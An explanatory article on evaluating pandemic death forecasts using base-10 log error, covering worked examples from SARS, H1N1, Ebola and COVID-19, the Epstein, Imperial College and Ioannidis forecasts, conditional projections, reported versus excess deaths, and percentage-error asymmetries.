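# How to judge a forecast of pandemic deaths when the error is measured in orders of magnitude

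## What it means to miss by an order of magnitude

A pandemic death forecast is an estimate of how many people an infectious disease will kill, made before the deaths can be counted. Epidemiologists, statisticians, government agencies and amateurs issue these forecasts, and health ministries and hospitals use them to plan. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) defines a forecast slightly more broadly, as a quantitative statement about something not yet observed, based on the available data. The event may already have happened. For example, an estimate of cases on 15 April is still a forecast if it is made on 1 May using data that stop at 1 April.

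An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A forecast that is off by one order of magnitude gives ten times too many deaths or a tenth of the right number, and misses of that size are common in epidemic forecasting. Nadella, Swaminathan and Subramanian (2020) reviewed forecasts from three earlier outbreaks in *Forecasting efforts from prior epidemics and COVID-19 predictions*. The only forecast they found for SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2002 and 2003, predicted 4,432 cases in Canada by June 2003, and the actual number was 188. Two forecasts for the H1N1 influenza pandemic predicted 2,000 to 2,500 cases in the United States by June 2009, when there were about 100,000. For the Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014, they compared 35 predictions with the eventual deaths, converting cases into deaths where a study had forecast only cases. Thirteen of the 35 were within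 50% of the actual number. The worst underestimate, for Guinea, was about nine times too low, and the worst overestimate, for Liberia, was about 96 times too high.

### Logarithms and log error

The base-10 logarithm of a number, written log₁₀, is the exponent that turns 10 into that number. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, because 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, and the logarithm of 1,000,000 is 6. For powers of ten, the logarithm equals the number of zeros. Other numbers fall in between, so 774, which is a little less than 1,000, has a logarithm of 2.89.

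Logarithms are useful here because they turn ratios into distances. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio:

log₁₀(a) − log₁₀(b) = log₁₀(a / b)

The step from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 is therefore as long as the step from 1 million to 10 million. Both are 1 unit, although the first adds 9,000 deaths and the second adds 9 million. A few conversions are worth keeping in mind:

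| Difference in log₁₀ | Factor between the two numbers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1.26 |
| 0.3 | about 2 |
| 0.5 | about 3 (3.16) |
| 0.7 | about 5 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | about 32 |
| 2 | 100 |

When factors multiply, their logarithms add. A factor of 2 followed by a factor of 5 makes a factor of 10, and the base-10 logarithms of 2 and 5, about 0.3 and 0.7, add to 1.

The log error of a forecast is the distance between forecast and outcome on this scale, with the sign dropped:

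log error = | log₁₀(forecast) − log₁₀(outcome) |

A log error of 0 means a perfect forecast, and a log error of 1 means a tenfold miss. The log error is 1.37 for the SARS forecast for Canada, 1.6 to 1.7 for the H1N1 forecasts, and 0.96 and 1.98 for the two extreme Ebola forecasts, for Guinea and Liberia respectively. Because the log error is given without its sign, anyone who reports it also has to say whether the forecast was too high or too low.

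Statisticians often prefer the natural logarithm, whose base is about 2.718. On that scale a tenfold miss is 2.303, and dividing by 2.303 brings it back to base 10. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, work with natural logarithms, and their paper is also the source of two handy terms. To score the counts themselves is to score on the natural scale. To take logarithms of forecast and outcome first, and then score, is to score on the log scale. (The "natural" scale, confusingly, is the one without the natural logarithm.)

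### Why pandemic deaths suit the scale

Early in an epidemic, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections multiply because each infected person infects some average number of others, who do the same. *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* gives the standard formula as I(t) = I₀e^(αt), where I₀ is the number of infections at the start, t is the number of days elapsed and α is the rate at which infected people infect others. The number of infections doubles every ln 2 / α days, where ln is the natural logarithm.

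Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, estimated that confirmed cases in Europe in early 2020 doubled about every three days before governments imposed strong distancing measures, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days across countries. At that rate, cases rise roughly tenfold in ten days. A forecaster who had the growth rate exactly right but was wrong by ten days about when growth would stop would therefore miss by a factor of about ten.

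Errors in the growth rate also compound. Most early published estimates of the doubling time were between five and seven days. Suppose a modeller assumed six days and projected 30 days of unchecked growth, which gives five doublings, or a 32-fold rise. If the true doubling time were three days, there would be ten doublings, or a 1,024-fold rise. An error of a factor of 2 in the doubling time would make the projected count too low by a factor of 32, a log error of 1.5.

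Bosse and colleagues generalise this relation. If a forecaster starts from the right count, the log error after t days (in natural logarithms) is t times the error in the average daily growth rate. So among forecasts over the same period, those with smaller log errors estimated the epidemic's speed more accurately. The argument is strongest in the first weeks. Later, people change their behaviour, immunity builds up and waves follow one another, so the average growth rate over a whole pandemic is much less informative than the rate in its first month.

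The other reason for the scale is that past death tolls vary so widely. SARS is at the low end, and it never became a pandemic in the usual sense. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) lists 8,096 cases in 29 countries and areas. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) uses national death records to estimate respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) collects published estimates for the influenza pandemics of 1918 and 1957. The newest figure for COVID-19 comes from WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) and covers excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from past trends.

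| Outbreak | Estimated deaths | log₁₀ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | 774 | 2.89 | WHO |
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | 123,000–203,000 | 5.09–5.31 | Simonsen and colleagues |
| "Asian flu", 1957–58 | 1.7–2.7 million | 6.23–6.43 | Our World in Data |
| COVID-19, 2020–23 | 22.1 million | 7.34 | WHO |
| "Spanish flu", from 1918 | 17.4–100 million | 7.24–8.00 | Our World in Data |

The 1918 toll was between 22,000 and 129,000 times the SARS toll, or 4.4 to 5.1 orders of magnitude greater. Few recorded pandemics killed more people. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) estimates that the Black Death killed about 50 million people in Europe and gives no comprehensive figure for elsewhere. The ranges reflect uncertainty in the tolls, which matters when measuring a forecast's error.

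These outbreaks do not fit on one ordinary bar chart. If a bar one metre tall stands for 50 million deaths in 1918, the bar for 2009 is four millimetres tall at most, and the bar for SARS is thinner than a hair. A forecast 10% off a toll of 50 million misses by 5 million deaths, more than SARS, the 2009 pandemic and the 1957 pandemic killed combined. A forecaster's average error in deaths over all five outbreaks would therefore depend almost entirely on the forecasts for 1918 and COVID-19. For this reason, Lauer and colleagues recommend measures that do not depend on scale, and they name logged errors as one way to reduce that dependence.

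### Two forecasters and one outcome

Suppose that a pandemic kills 1,000,000 people. Before it spread, one forecaster said 100,000 and another said 10,000,000.

| | Low forecaster | High forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Outcome | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Raw error (deaths) | 900,000 | 9,000,000 |
| log₁₀ of forecast | 5 | 7 |
| log₁₀ of outcome | 6 | 6 |
| Log error | 1 | 1 |

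Raw error, the difference between forecast and actual deaths, is ten times larger for the forecast that was ten times too high than for the one that was ten times too low. The ratio is the same for percentage error, which is 900% for the high forecast and 90% for the low one. The two forecasts have the same log error.

The growth formula shows how equal and opposite errors in the growth rate can produce both results. Suppose both forecasters started from the correct count and looked 100 days ahead, but one underestimated the average growth rate by 0.023 a day and the other overestimated it by the same amount. Compounding would turn the first error into a shortfall of 900,000 deaths and the second into an excess of 9,000,000. Bosse and colleagues derive this asymmetry for any such pair of errors. The low forecast always has the smaller raw error, and the gap widens with time.

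If a pandemic kills a million people, forecasts of 100,000 and 10 million deaths are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the first misses by 900,000 deaths and the second by 9 million. Whether they are equally wrong depends on what the forecast is for. A modeller who wants to know which forecaster better understood the transmission of the disease has reason to call it a draw. An official who used the forecast to buy vaccine or hospital beds has to count people, and so has reason to consider the high forecast worse. The same official might still fear the low forecast more, since a country that expects 100,000 deaths and gets a million will have prepared for a much smaller epidemic. Much of the dispute over how to score epidemic forecasts is about which of these concerns a score should reflect.

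### Three forms of forecast

Both forecasters in the example gave a single number. That is the simplest of the three forms a forecast of deaths can take.

A *point forecast* is one number: "The pandemic will kill 100,000 people."

A *predictive distribution* spreads probability over all possible outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance of fewer than 100,000 deaths, an 80% chance of between 100,000 and 10 million, and a 10% chance of more than 10 million. Forecasters often use finer ranges or a curve.

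A *threshold probability* is the chance that deaths will exceed a stated number, for example a 10% chance that the pandemic will kill more than 10 million people.

The distribution contains the most information. You can use it to calculate a threshold probability, as in the last two examples, or reduce it to a point forecast, but you can't recover the distribution from either one. Lauer and colleagues illustrate the difference with dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. A point forecast for one week in Singapore might be 25 cases. A probabilistic forecast might also have 25 as the most likely number, but with only a 10% chance of exactly 25 cases.

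Summarizing a distribution of pandemic deaths as one number can do real damage. Suppose a forecaster thinks a new virus has an 80% chance of dying out after about 1,000 deaths and a 20% chance of killing 5 million. The median, the value with half the probability on either side, is 1,000. The mean is 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 5,000,000, or about 1 million. Both are reasonable point forecasts of the same belief, yet they differ by three orders of magnitude. The forecaster also considers a death toll near the mean all but impossible. Lauer and colleagues warn of this case, in which officials prepare for a medium-sized outbreak when the likely futures are a small one and a large one. The problem gets worse with heavy tails, where rare and very large outcomes dominate the average.

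Forecasts often fall between a single number and a full probability distribution. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey in which 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public made numerical predictions about COVID-19 by the end of that year. Each person gave a best guess, along with a lower and an upper bound meant to have a 75% chance of containing the true answer. A judge can use that range to check whether someone who missed by a factor of ten had at least allowed for the possibility, which a point forecast alone doesn't show.

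Judging any of these forecasts takes several steps, and the order matters. The judge first establishes what the forecaster was predicting (which deaths, where, by what date, and on what assumptions) and how many people died. The judge then calculates the size of the miss for a single number, or a score for a distribution or a threshold probability. Next, the judge checks whether a simple baseline forecast, made without special insight, would have done any better, and weighs the consequences of being too high or too low. Finally, the judge reports the result in neutral words, since "ten times too high" and "off by nine million deaths" both describe the high forecaster's miss.

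## Settle what was forecast and how many people died

The judge should write down the forecast's count, place, end date and assumptions, along with the forecaster's stated uncertainty. Forecasters often leave out one or two of these, and a reader who fills the gap carelessly can raise or lower the forecast by an order of magnitude before scoring begins.

### Which number, where and by when

Sometimes it is unclear what number was forecast. In March 2020 Richard Epstein, a law professor at New York University, argued in an article for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, that governments were overreacting to COVID-19. He thought it "more probable than not" that fewer than 50,000 people would die worldwide. For the United States, Reason's *Richard Epstein* quotes his original sentence, which was that if deaths rose at about the same rate, the 67 so far "should translate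 into about 500 deaths at the end". The article now on the website of the Hoover Institution (2020) gives 5,000 instead. According to a correction of 24 March, Epstein had intended a figure ten times larger than 5,000, which would be 50,000. An editor's note of 21 April withdrew that explanation as an editing error and explained that 5,000 was ten times the 500 in the first draft.

According to Dorf (2020), in *Richard Epstein's Laffer Curve of Death*, Epstein called the 500 a "stupid gaffe", but it does not look like a typing error. His own sentence assumed that US deaths would grow at the same rate as world deaths. The world toll was just over 6,500 when he wrote, so his world forecast of 50,000 was about 7.7 times as many, and 7.7 times the US toll of 67 is 516. The 5,000 uses a different rule, a tenth of the world total, and by 24 March the US toll had already reached 592. A judge should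 therefore score 500 as the original forecast and 5,000 as a revision made with more data. The US figure of 50,000 came from an editing error and was never Epstein's forecast.

The choice matters a great deal. The United States officially reported 840,251 COVID-19 deaths from March 2020 to December 2021, according to CIDRAP's *Early official COVID death tolls may have undercounted by 19%*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.)

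| US figure | Origin | Log error against 840,251 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Epstein's first wording | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | His revision | 2.2 |
| 50,000 | The mistaken correction | 1.2 |

Confusing the places that forecasts cover can be just as misleading. On 23 April 2020 the US toll alone reached 50,000, the number Epstein had predicted for the whole world, as Legal Planet's *Richard Epstein Strikes Again* (2020) pointed out. Anyone who mistook his world figure for his US figure would have judged the forecast exactly right that day.

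The judge also has to choose an end date, because Epstein wrote only "at the end". His forecast of 5,000 deaths had a log error of 1 on 23 April 2020 and 2.2 at the end of 2021, because the toll had grown 17-fold. A forecast of the total toll with no date attached covers the whole epidemic, so the judge should use the latest date for which good counts exist, state it, and apply it to every forecaster in the comparison.

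Readers can also mistake what a forecast counts. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected up to 1.4 million Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 if nobody took further action and communities did not change their behaviour. People sometimes remember this figure as deaths. It also includes unreported cases, which the CDC allowed for by multiplying reported cases by 2.5. Without that correction the projection was 550,000. The two countries reported about 25,000 cases over the whole epidemic. Comparing 1.4 million with 25,000 gives a log error of 1.75, but it sets an estimate of all cases against a count of reported ones. Comparing 550,000 with 25,000 gives 1.34. The difference of 0.4 units, a factor of about 2.5, comes from the mismatch in what was counted.

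### Assumptions and stated uncertainty

The total deaths in an epidemic are the product of three quantities:

deaths = population × share infected × infection fatality ratio

The infection fatality ratio is the share of infected people who die. Two documents from March 2020 used very different values in this formula, and comparing them shows where a gap of more than two orders of magnitude came from.

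On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which became known as Report 9. The team simulated people meeting in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and they estimated an infection fatality ratio of 0.9% for Great Britain. In the simulation, 81% of the population caught the virus if nobody did anything to slow it. Great Britain has about 65 million people, so these figures imply 65,000,000 × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 474,000 deaths. The full simulation gave 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

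Those totals are for an epidemic in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour", a condition stated in the paragraph that leads up to them. Ferguson and colleagues also simulated what governments might do. They estimated that isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing people over 70 would halve the deaths.

A day later John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine and epidemiology at Stanford, published *A fiasco in the making?* (Ioannidis, 2020) in the health news outlet STAT. He complained that governments were making decisions without reliable data. He based his fatality ratio on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship on which seven of about 700 infected people had died, and adjusting for age gave a US ratio of 0.125%. Because there were so few deaths and the tourists' health might have differed from that of other Americans,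 he widened the estimate to between 0.05% and 1% (passage reproduced on the blog Rad Geek People's Daily). He then took 0.3% as a middle value, assumed that 1% of Americans would catch the virus, and arrived at about 10,000 deaths.

| Input | Ferguson and colleagues | Ioannidis | Ratio | Difference in log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share infected | 81% | 1% | 81 | 1.9 |
| Infection fatality ratio | 0.9% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.5 |
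| US deaths | 2.2 million | 10,000 | 220 | 2.3 |

(The two differences add to 2.4 and not 2.3 mainly because the 0.9% is for Great Britain, whose population is older than that of the United States.)

On a log scale, about four-fifths of the gap between the two documents comes from the share of people infected. Ioannidis argued mostly about the fatality ratio, but the two estimates of that ratio differ only by a factor of 3, and his stated range includes the Imperial estimate. He assumed that 1% of people would be infected and gave no probability that this would hold.

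Taking his range for the fatality ratio, a US population of 330 million and either document's share infected gives these totals:

| Fatality ratio | US deaths if 1% are infected | US deaths if 81% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,650 | 134,000 |
| 0.3% | 9,900 | 802,000 |
| 1% | 33,000 | 2.7 million |

The largest total is about 1,600 times the smallest. *The Ioannidis Affair*, a defense of Ioannidis in Scientific American to which the magazine later attached a list of errors and omissions, stresses this uncertainty. It describes 10,000 US deaths as the low end of the possible toll and a disaster on the scale of 1918 as the high end. If that reading is right, the judge should not score 10,000 as his best guess. But that range would contain the outcome of almost any pandemic, so Ioannidis earns little credit for including the actual toll.

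Report 9 has the opposite problem, since many readers remember only its figure of 510,000 deaths. Its 95% interval for the fatality ratio ran from 0.4% to 1.4%. Holding everything else fixed, that gives a range of 227,000 to 793,000 deaths, a spread of 0.54 log units. The judge should write that range next to the headline figure, together with the condition.

### Testing a projection whose condition never held

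A conditional projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions. Nobody can score Report 9's projection of 2.2 million deaths directly, because governments closed schools and businesses and people stayed at home. The same is true of the CDC's Ebola projection, because treatment units and safer burials followed it. Such projections can still be tested indirectly in several ways, each of which checks a different part of the projection.

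If government measures and public caution prevented more deaths than they caused, the actual toll is a minimum for what would have happened without them. A projection for an epidemic without restrictions therefore fails if it is below the actual toll, but being above the toll doesn't confirm it. The official US toll by the end of 2021 was 840,251, so Report 9's projection of 2.2 million passes and Epstein's of 5,000 fails badly. Dorf describes Epstein's figure as a forecast of what would happen even without substantial government intervention, and far more people than that died with intervention. Epstein's article argued that models exaggerated the danger because they underestimated how much people would adapt, so he cannot blame the miss on adaptation.

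Another test is to check the inputs one at a time, starting with those that most affect the number being forecast. Report 9's assumptions imply that infections would double about every five days at the start. (With 2.4 new infections per case and 6.5 days between one infection and the next, the daily growth rate is ln 2.4 / 6.5, or 0.135, and ln 2 / 0.135 is 5.1 days.) Pellis and colleagues later estimated about three days for Europe. The error was serious for predicting when hospitals would fill, but it hardly affects total deaths, because the share infected can't rise above 100%, and going from 81% to 100% would add only 23% to the deaths, or 0.09 log units. The fatality ratio matters more because its spread is 0.54 log units.

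The same approach shows that Ioannidis's essay was far too low in assuming that 1% of Americans would be infected, since 840,251 deaths among 3.3 million infected people would mean that a quarter of them died. His fatality ratios are harder to test because a judge needs to know how many people caught the virus, but the death toll sets a minimum for them. At 0.05%, the bottom of his range, infecting every American once would have killed only 165,000 people, so that ratio was too low. At 0.3%, it would have killed about 990,000. CIDRAP reports a 2026 estimate of 995,787 US COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, based on a machine-learning model trained on death certificates. For 0.3% to be right, practically everyone would have had to catch the virus by then, and by 2021 vaccines were already protecting many of those who did.

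Forecasters often publish several scenarios, and the judge can score whichever came closest to events. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) projected UK deaths up to December 2021. A summary of the paper by SPS, part of the National Health Service, gives a median of 350,000 deaths with no measures and 50,000 under the strictest lockdowns. These figures differ by a factor of 7, or 0.85 units, while the two unmitigated projections, 350,000 for the UK and 510,000 for Great Britain, differ by only 0.16. The choice of scenario therefore matters much more than the choice of model. In one CDC Ebola scenario, about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated by late December 2014, and the epidemic had almost ended by 20 January 2015.

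Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, said within ten days of Report 9 that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators accused him of backtracking. Truth or Fiction (2020) found that he was describing an epidemic with restrictions in force, and that his estimate of how fast the virus spread had gone up. The earlier figure of 510,000 assumed no restrictions, so the two forecasts don't contradict each other, even though they differ by 1.4 log units. Restrictions did come and stayed for months, so the 20,000 forecast can be scored. It was too low, as UK hospital deaths alone passed that number on 25 April 2020.

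Finally, a judge can look for places where events came closer to the condition, though the comparison is rough because every country took some action. About 590,000 people die in Great Britain in a normal year, so 510,000 extra deaths would have raised mortality over two years by about 43%. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated that mortality in 2020 and 2021 rose by 97% in Peru, 51% in Ecuador and 49% in Bolivia. Those countries have younger populations and fewer deaths in normal years, so the same number of extra deaths per person produces a larger percentage increase. Still, increases as large as the one Report 9 projected did happen in countries that imposed restrictions.

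### When the condition becomes an excuse

"It was only a projection" is a fair defence if the forecaster stated the condition alongside the number when publishing it. Ferguson and colleagues did this, and they also called their condition unlikely. A condition first stated after the outcome is known deserves no weight.

The kind of condition matters too. Report 9 and the CDC's Ebola projection depended on what governments and citizens would do, and an epidemiologist has no special ability to predict that. Ioannidis's figure depended on how many people would catch the virus, which is much of what a death forecast is supposed to predict. With the share infected fixed in advance, the only thing left to get right is the fatality ratio. The 10,000 can fairly illustrate what a 0.3% fatality ratio would mean in a small epidemic, but anyone who cites it as a reason to expect few deaths has to defend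 the 1% as well. (Ioannidis's later dispute with the writer Nassim Taleb turned on which mistakes cost more.)

Forecasters also lose the defence if they, or people promoting their work, present the conditional number as the expected one. Epstein did this with his opponents' number. In the correction of 24 March, he called his adjusted figure "far more accurate" than the common claim that a million Americans could die. The comparison was unfair because that claim was a warning about an unchecked epidemic, whereas his figure was an ordinary forecast. His figure of 5,000 was also much further from the 840,251 reported deaths, with a log error of 2.2 compared with 0.08 for a million.

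Some projections assume a condition that can never hold, such as people not changing their behaviour when they see others dying. The actual death toll cannot directly refute such a projection, so the forecasters can reasonably ask for indirect tests, such as checking the fatality ratio. If they reject those as well, nothing could count against the projection, and it should not be treated as evidence.

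### Reported deaths and excess deaths

Epidemics usually have at least two death tolls to compare a forecast with. Reported deaths are those that officials attributed to the disease, and researchers use excess deaths to account for deaths that officials missed.

For COVID-19, estimated excess deaths are about three times reported deaths. Msemburi and colleagues, working for WHO, estimated 14.83 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a 95% interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. Governments reported 5.42 million deaths. The ratio is 2.74, or 0.44 log units. For 2020 to 2023, WHO now estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, compared with 7.0 million reported, a gap of 0.50 log units.

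*Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, a rival analysis of the same two years, lists several reasons for the gap. Health systems generally did not record COVID-19 as the cause without a positive test. Countries used different definitions, and some had poor systems for registering deaths or political reasons not to count them. Excess deaths, however, also include people who died because hospitals could not treat them for something else.

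Reported counts of COVID-19 deaths are usually too low. In *Manipulation of information in times of crisis*, Karlinsky and Shayo (2026) used records of deaths from all causes in 134 countries and found that governments reported 5.08 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, when the true number was 12.47 million, a gap of 0.39 log units. They concluded that between 45% and 55% of governments misreported deaths, that the misreporting played down the toll, and that limited capacity to diagnose and record deaths explains only a small part of it. Some of the undercount may still be innocent, since they also point out that some officials record a death as COVID-19 only when they are certain (reported by Phelan, 2026, in *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*). Karlinsky also worked on the WHO estimates, so the agreement between the two studies is not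 fully independent. For judging forecasts, the direction of the error matters more than the motive, because using counts that are too low helps forecasters who guessed low.

The worldwide average hides big differences between countries and years. In the United States the gap between reported deaths and the machine-learning estimate is 0.07 units, too small to matter for any of Epstein's three numbers. For India, Msemburi and colleagues estimated 4.74 million excess deaths, about ten times the roughly 480,000 that the government had reported, so the choice of count changes a forecast's error by an order of magnitude. In France excess deaths were lower than reported deaths. WHO found nearly one additional death for every reported one in 2020, and about nine by 2023, when countries had largely stopped testing. A forecast for 2023 alone could therefore match one count exactly and be ten times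 too high or too low under the other.

Excess deaths are also an estimate, because they depend on how researchers calculate the number of people who would have died anyway. Msemburi and colleagues' standard method gave 195,000 excess deaths in Germany, with an interval of 161,000 to 229,000. They traced the high figure to an adjustment that had raised the German counts for 2016 to 2018, which made 2019 look like a dip and lowered the expected number of deaths. With unadjusted data and a straight-line trend, they got 122,000, with an interval of 101,000 to 143,000. Each interval shows the uncertainty only if its method is right, and the two do not overlap, so the choice of method mattered more here. Even so, the two estimates differ by only 0.20 log units, which someone judging tenfold misses can mostly ignore.

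### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The gap is wider for the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, because far fewer patients had a laboratory test. By August 2010 WHO had received reports of 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths. CDC's first global estimate (2012) was between 151,700 and 575,400 deaths in the first year, and CIDRAP's *CDC estimate of global H1N1 pandemic deaths* (2012) gives a central figure of about 284,000. The central figure is 15 times the confirmed count, or 1.2 log units above it, and the ends of the range are 0.9 and 1.5 log units above the confirmed count.

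Even this range understates the uncertainty. The researchers had case data from only 12 countries and fatality ratios from five, and they extrapolated to the rest of the world. Simonsen and colleagues report that the published range of 105,700 to 395,600 respiratory deaths covers only the middle half of the distribution. The 5th and 95th percentiles are 39,000 and 1,315,800, a spread of 1.5 log units in the death toll itself.

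Simonsen and colleagues' range falls inside the CDC's, but the two studies differ on where people died. The CDC-led team found that more than half of the deaths occurred in Africa and Southeast Asia. Simonsen and colleagues, whose death records came from countries with about 35% of the world's population, found the highest death rates in the Americas and a rate in South Africa many times lower than the CDC-led estimate. Because their total counts only deaths recorded as respiratory, they suggest that deaths from all causes may have reached 300,000 to 400,000. The verdict on any 2009 forecast, including the UK government's planning figure from that year, depends on which of these death tolls it is compared with.

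| Outbreak and period | Reported or confirmed | Estimated | Gap in log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, world, 2020–21 (Msemburi and colleagues) | 5.42 million | 14.83 million | 0.44 |
| COVID-19, 134 countries, 2020–21 (Karlinsky and Shayo) | 5.08 million | 12.47 million | 0.39 |
| COVID-19, world, 2020–23 (WHO) | 7.0 million | 22.1 million | 0.50 |
| COVID-19, US, March 2020 – December 2021 (CIDRAP) | 840,251 | 995,787 | 0.07 |
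| H1N1 influenza, world, first year (CDC) | 18,449 | 151,700–575,400 | 0.9–1.5 |

### Fix the count before scoring

The judge should choose the count before calculating any errors, since anyone who has already seen the scores will be tempted by the count that suits a favourite forecaster. If the forecaster named a count, the judge should use it. If not, the judge can usually infer one from the method. Epstein extrapolated from official tallies, so reported deaths are the natural comparison. Ferguson and colleagues multiplied infections by a fatality ratio, which gives every death the virus causes, including those of untested patients. An estimate of all COVID-19 deaths therefore suits their projection better than the official count does. Excess deaths fit slightly less well than that estimate because they include the effects of overwhelmed hospitals, which the projection left out.

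The next step is to compare the gap between the counts with the gap between the forecasts, both in log units, and to report the scores under both counts if the counts are further apart. Two forecasters' log errors can never differ by more than their forecasts do, so in that case switching counts can change a forecaster's error by more than the forecasters differ from each other. For example, two invented forecasts for 2009 of 50,000 and 200,000 deaths are 0.6 units apart, while the confirmed count and the CDC-led central estimate are 1.2 units apart.

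| Forecast | Log error against 18,449 confirmed deaths | Log error against 284,000 estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 200,000 | 1.04 | 0.15 |

The lower forecast wins under the confirmed count and loses under the estimate.

A ranking can also change when the forecasts are further apart than the counts, so a second check uses the midpoint of the two forecasts on the log scale, which is the square root of their product. If the midpoint lies between the two counts, switching counts reverses the ranking, and the judge should again report both. In the running example, the forecasts are 100,000 and 10,000,000, so their midpoint is 1,000,000, the same as the outcome, and the forecasters tie. Suppose that the outcome was a count of reported deaths and that excess deaths were 2.74 times higher, as they were for COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. Measured against excess deaths, the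 low forecaster's log error rises from 1 to 1.44 and the high forecaster's falls from 1 to 0.56. The high forecaster now clearly wins, although the counts are only 0.44 log units apart and the forecasts are 2 log units apart.

The forecasting platform Metaculus asked its users how many people would die of COVID-19 in 2020. A question like that needs a rule for which count will settle it. Forecasters who publish on their own can set such a rule by naming the source of the count, its cut-off date and, for excess deaths, the edition of the estimate.

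## Measure the miss of a single number

Forecasters commonly use five measures of the size of a miss. In the formulas, x is the forecast, y is the outcome, and the vertical bars remove any minus sign.

- absolute error = | x − y |
- percentage of the outcome = 100 × | x − y | / y
- percentage of the forecast = 100 × | x − y | / x
- symmetric percentage error = 100 × | x − y | / ((x + y) / 2)
- log error = | log₁₀(x) − log₁₀(y) |

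Absolute error is the textbook name for the raw error in deaths. People who quote a "percentage error" without saying more usually mean the percentage of the outcome. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, lists three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it. For an outcome of 1,000,000 deaths, the five measures give:

| | Low forecaster (100,000) | High forecaster (10,000,000) |
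|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 900,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Percentage of the outcome | 90% | 900% |
| Percentage of the forecast | 900% | 90% |
| Symmetric percentage error | 164% | 164% |
| Log error | 1 | 1 |

The high forecaster did worse on the first two measures and better on the third, and the two forecasters tied on the other two. Academic researchers often use squared error, (x − y)², which widens the gap in absolute error from 10 times to 100 times. When a judge averages squared errors over many forecasts, a few huge misses can determine the ranking. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a case from the M-competition, which compared forecasting methods on 1,001 data series. One researcher declared a method the most accurate because it had the lowest squared error, and another then showed that five of the 1,001 series had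 dominated the rankings.

### Why an underestimate stops at 100%

If a forecast is x deaths and the outcome is y, a forecast that is too low misses by 1 − x/y of the outcome, which reaches its maximum of 100% when the forecast is zero. A forecast that is too high misses by x/y − 1, which has no upper limit. If the miss is divided by the forecast instead, an overestimate can't miss by more than 100%, while an underestimate can miss by any amount.

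| Forecast ÷ outcome | % of the outcome | % of the forecast | Symmetric % | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 9,900% | 196% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 900% | 164% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 67% | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 11% | 10.5% | 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 10% | 9% | 9.5% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0.30 |
| 10 | 900% | 90% | 164% | 1 |
| 100 | 9,900% | 99% | 196% | 2 |

The percentage error of an underestimate cannot exceed 100%, so very different underestimates can get nearly the same score. Epstein's two US figures, 500 and 5,000, missed the official toll of 840,251 by 99.9% and 99.4%, although one was ten times the other. This limit can also reverse a ranking. The SARS forecast for Canada was too high by a factor of 24, and the lower of the two H1N1 forecasts for the United States was too low by a factor of 50. Their percentage errors were 2,257% and 98%, so the SARS forecast was 23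 times worse by that measure, but its log error was smaller, at 1.37 against 1.70.

*Measures of Model Performance Based On the Log Accuracy Ratio* (Morley, Brito and Welling, 2018) shows that percentage error can misrank forecasts even when they miss by much less than a factor of ten. The paper studies electrons in the Earth's radiation belts, whose numbers also range over several orders of magnitude. If the true value is 100,000, a model that predicts half of it has an error of 50%, while a model that predicts 1.75 times the true value has an error of 75%, even though its prediction is closer as a ratio. The same asymmetry affects tolerances such as "within 50% of the actual number", which was used to count the successful Ebola forecasts. It allows a forecast to be too low by a factor of 2 but too high by a factor of only 1.5.

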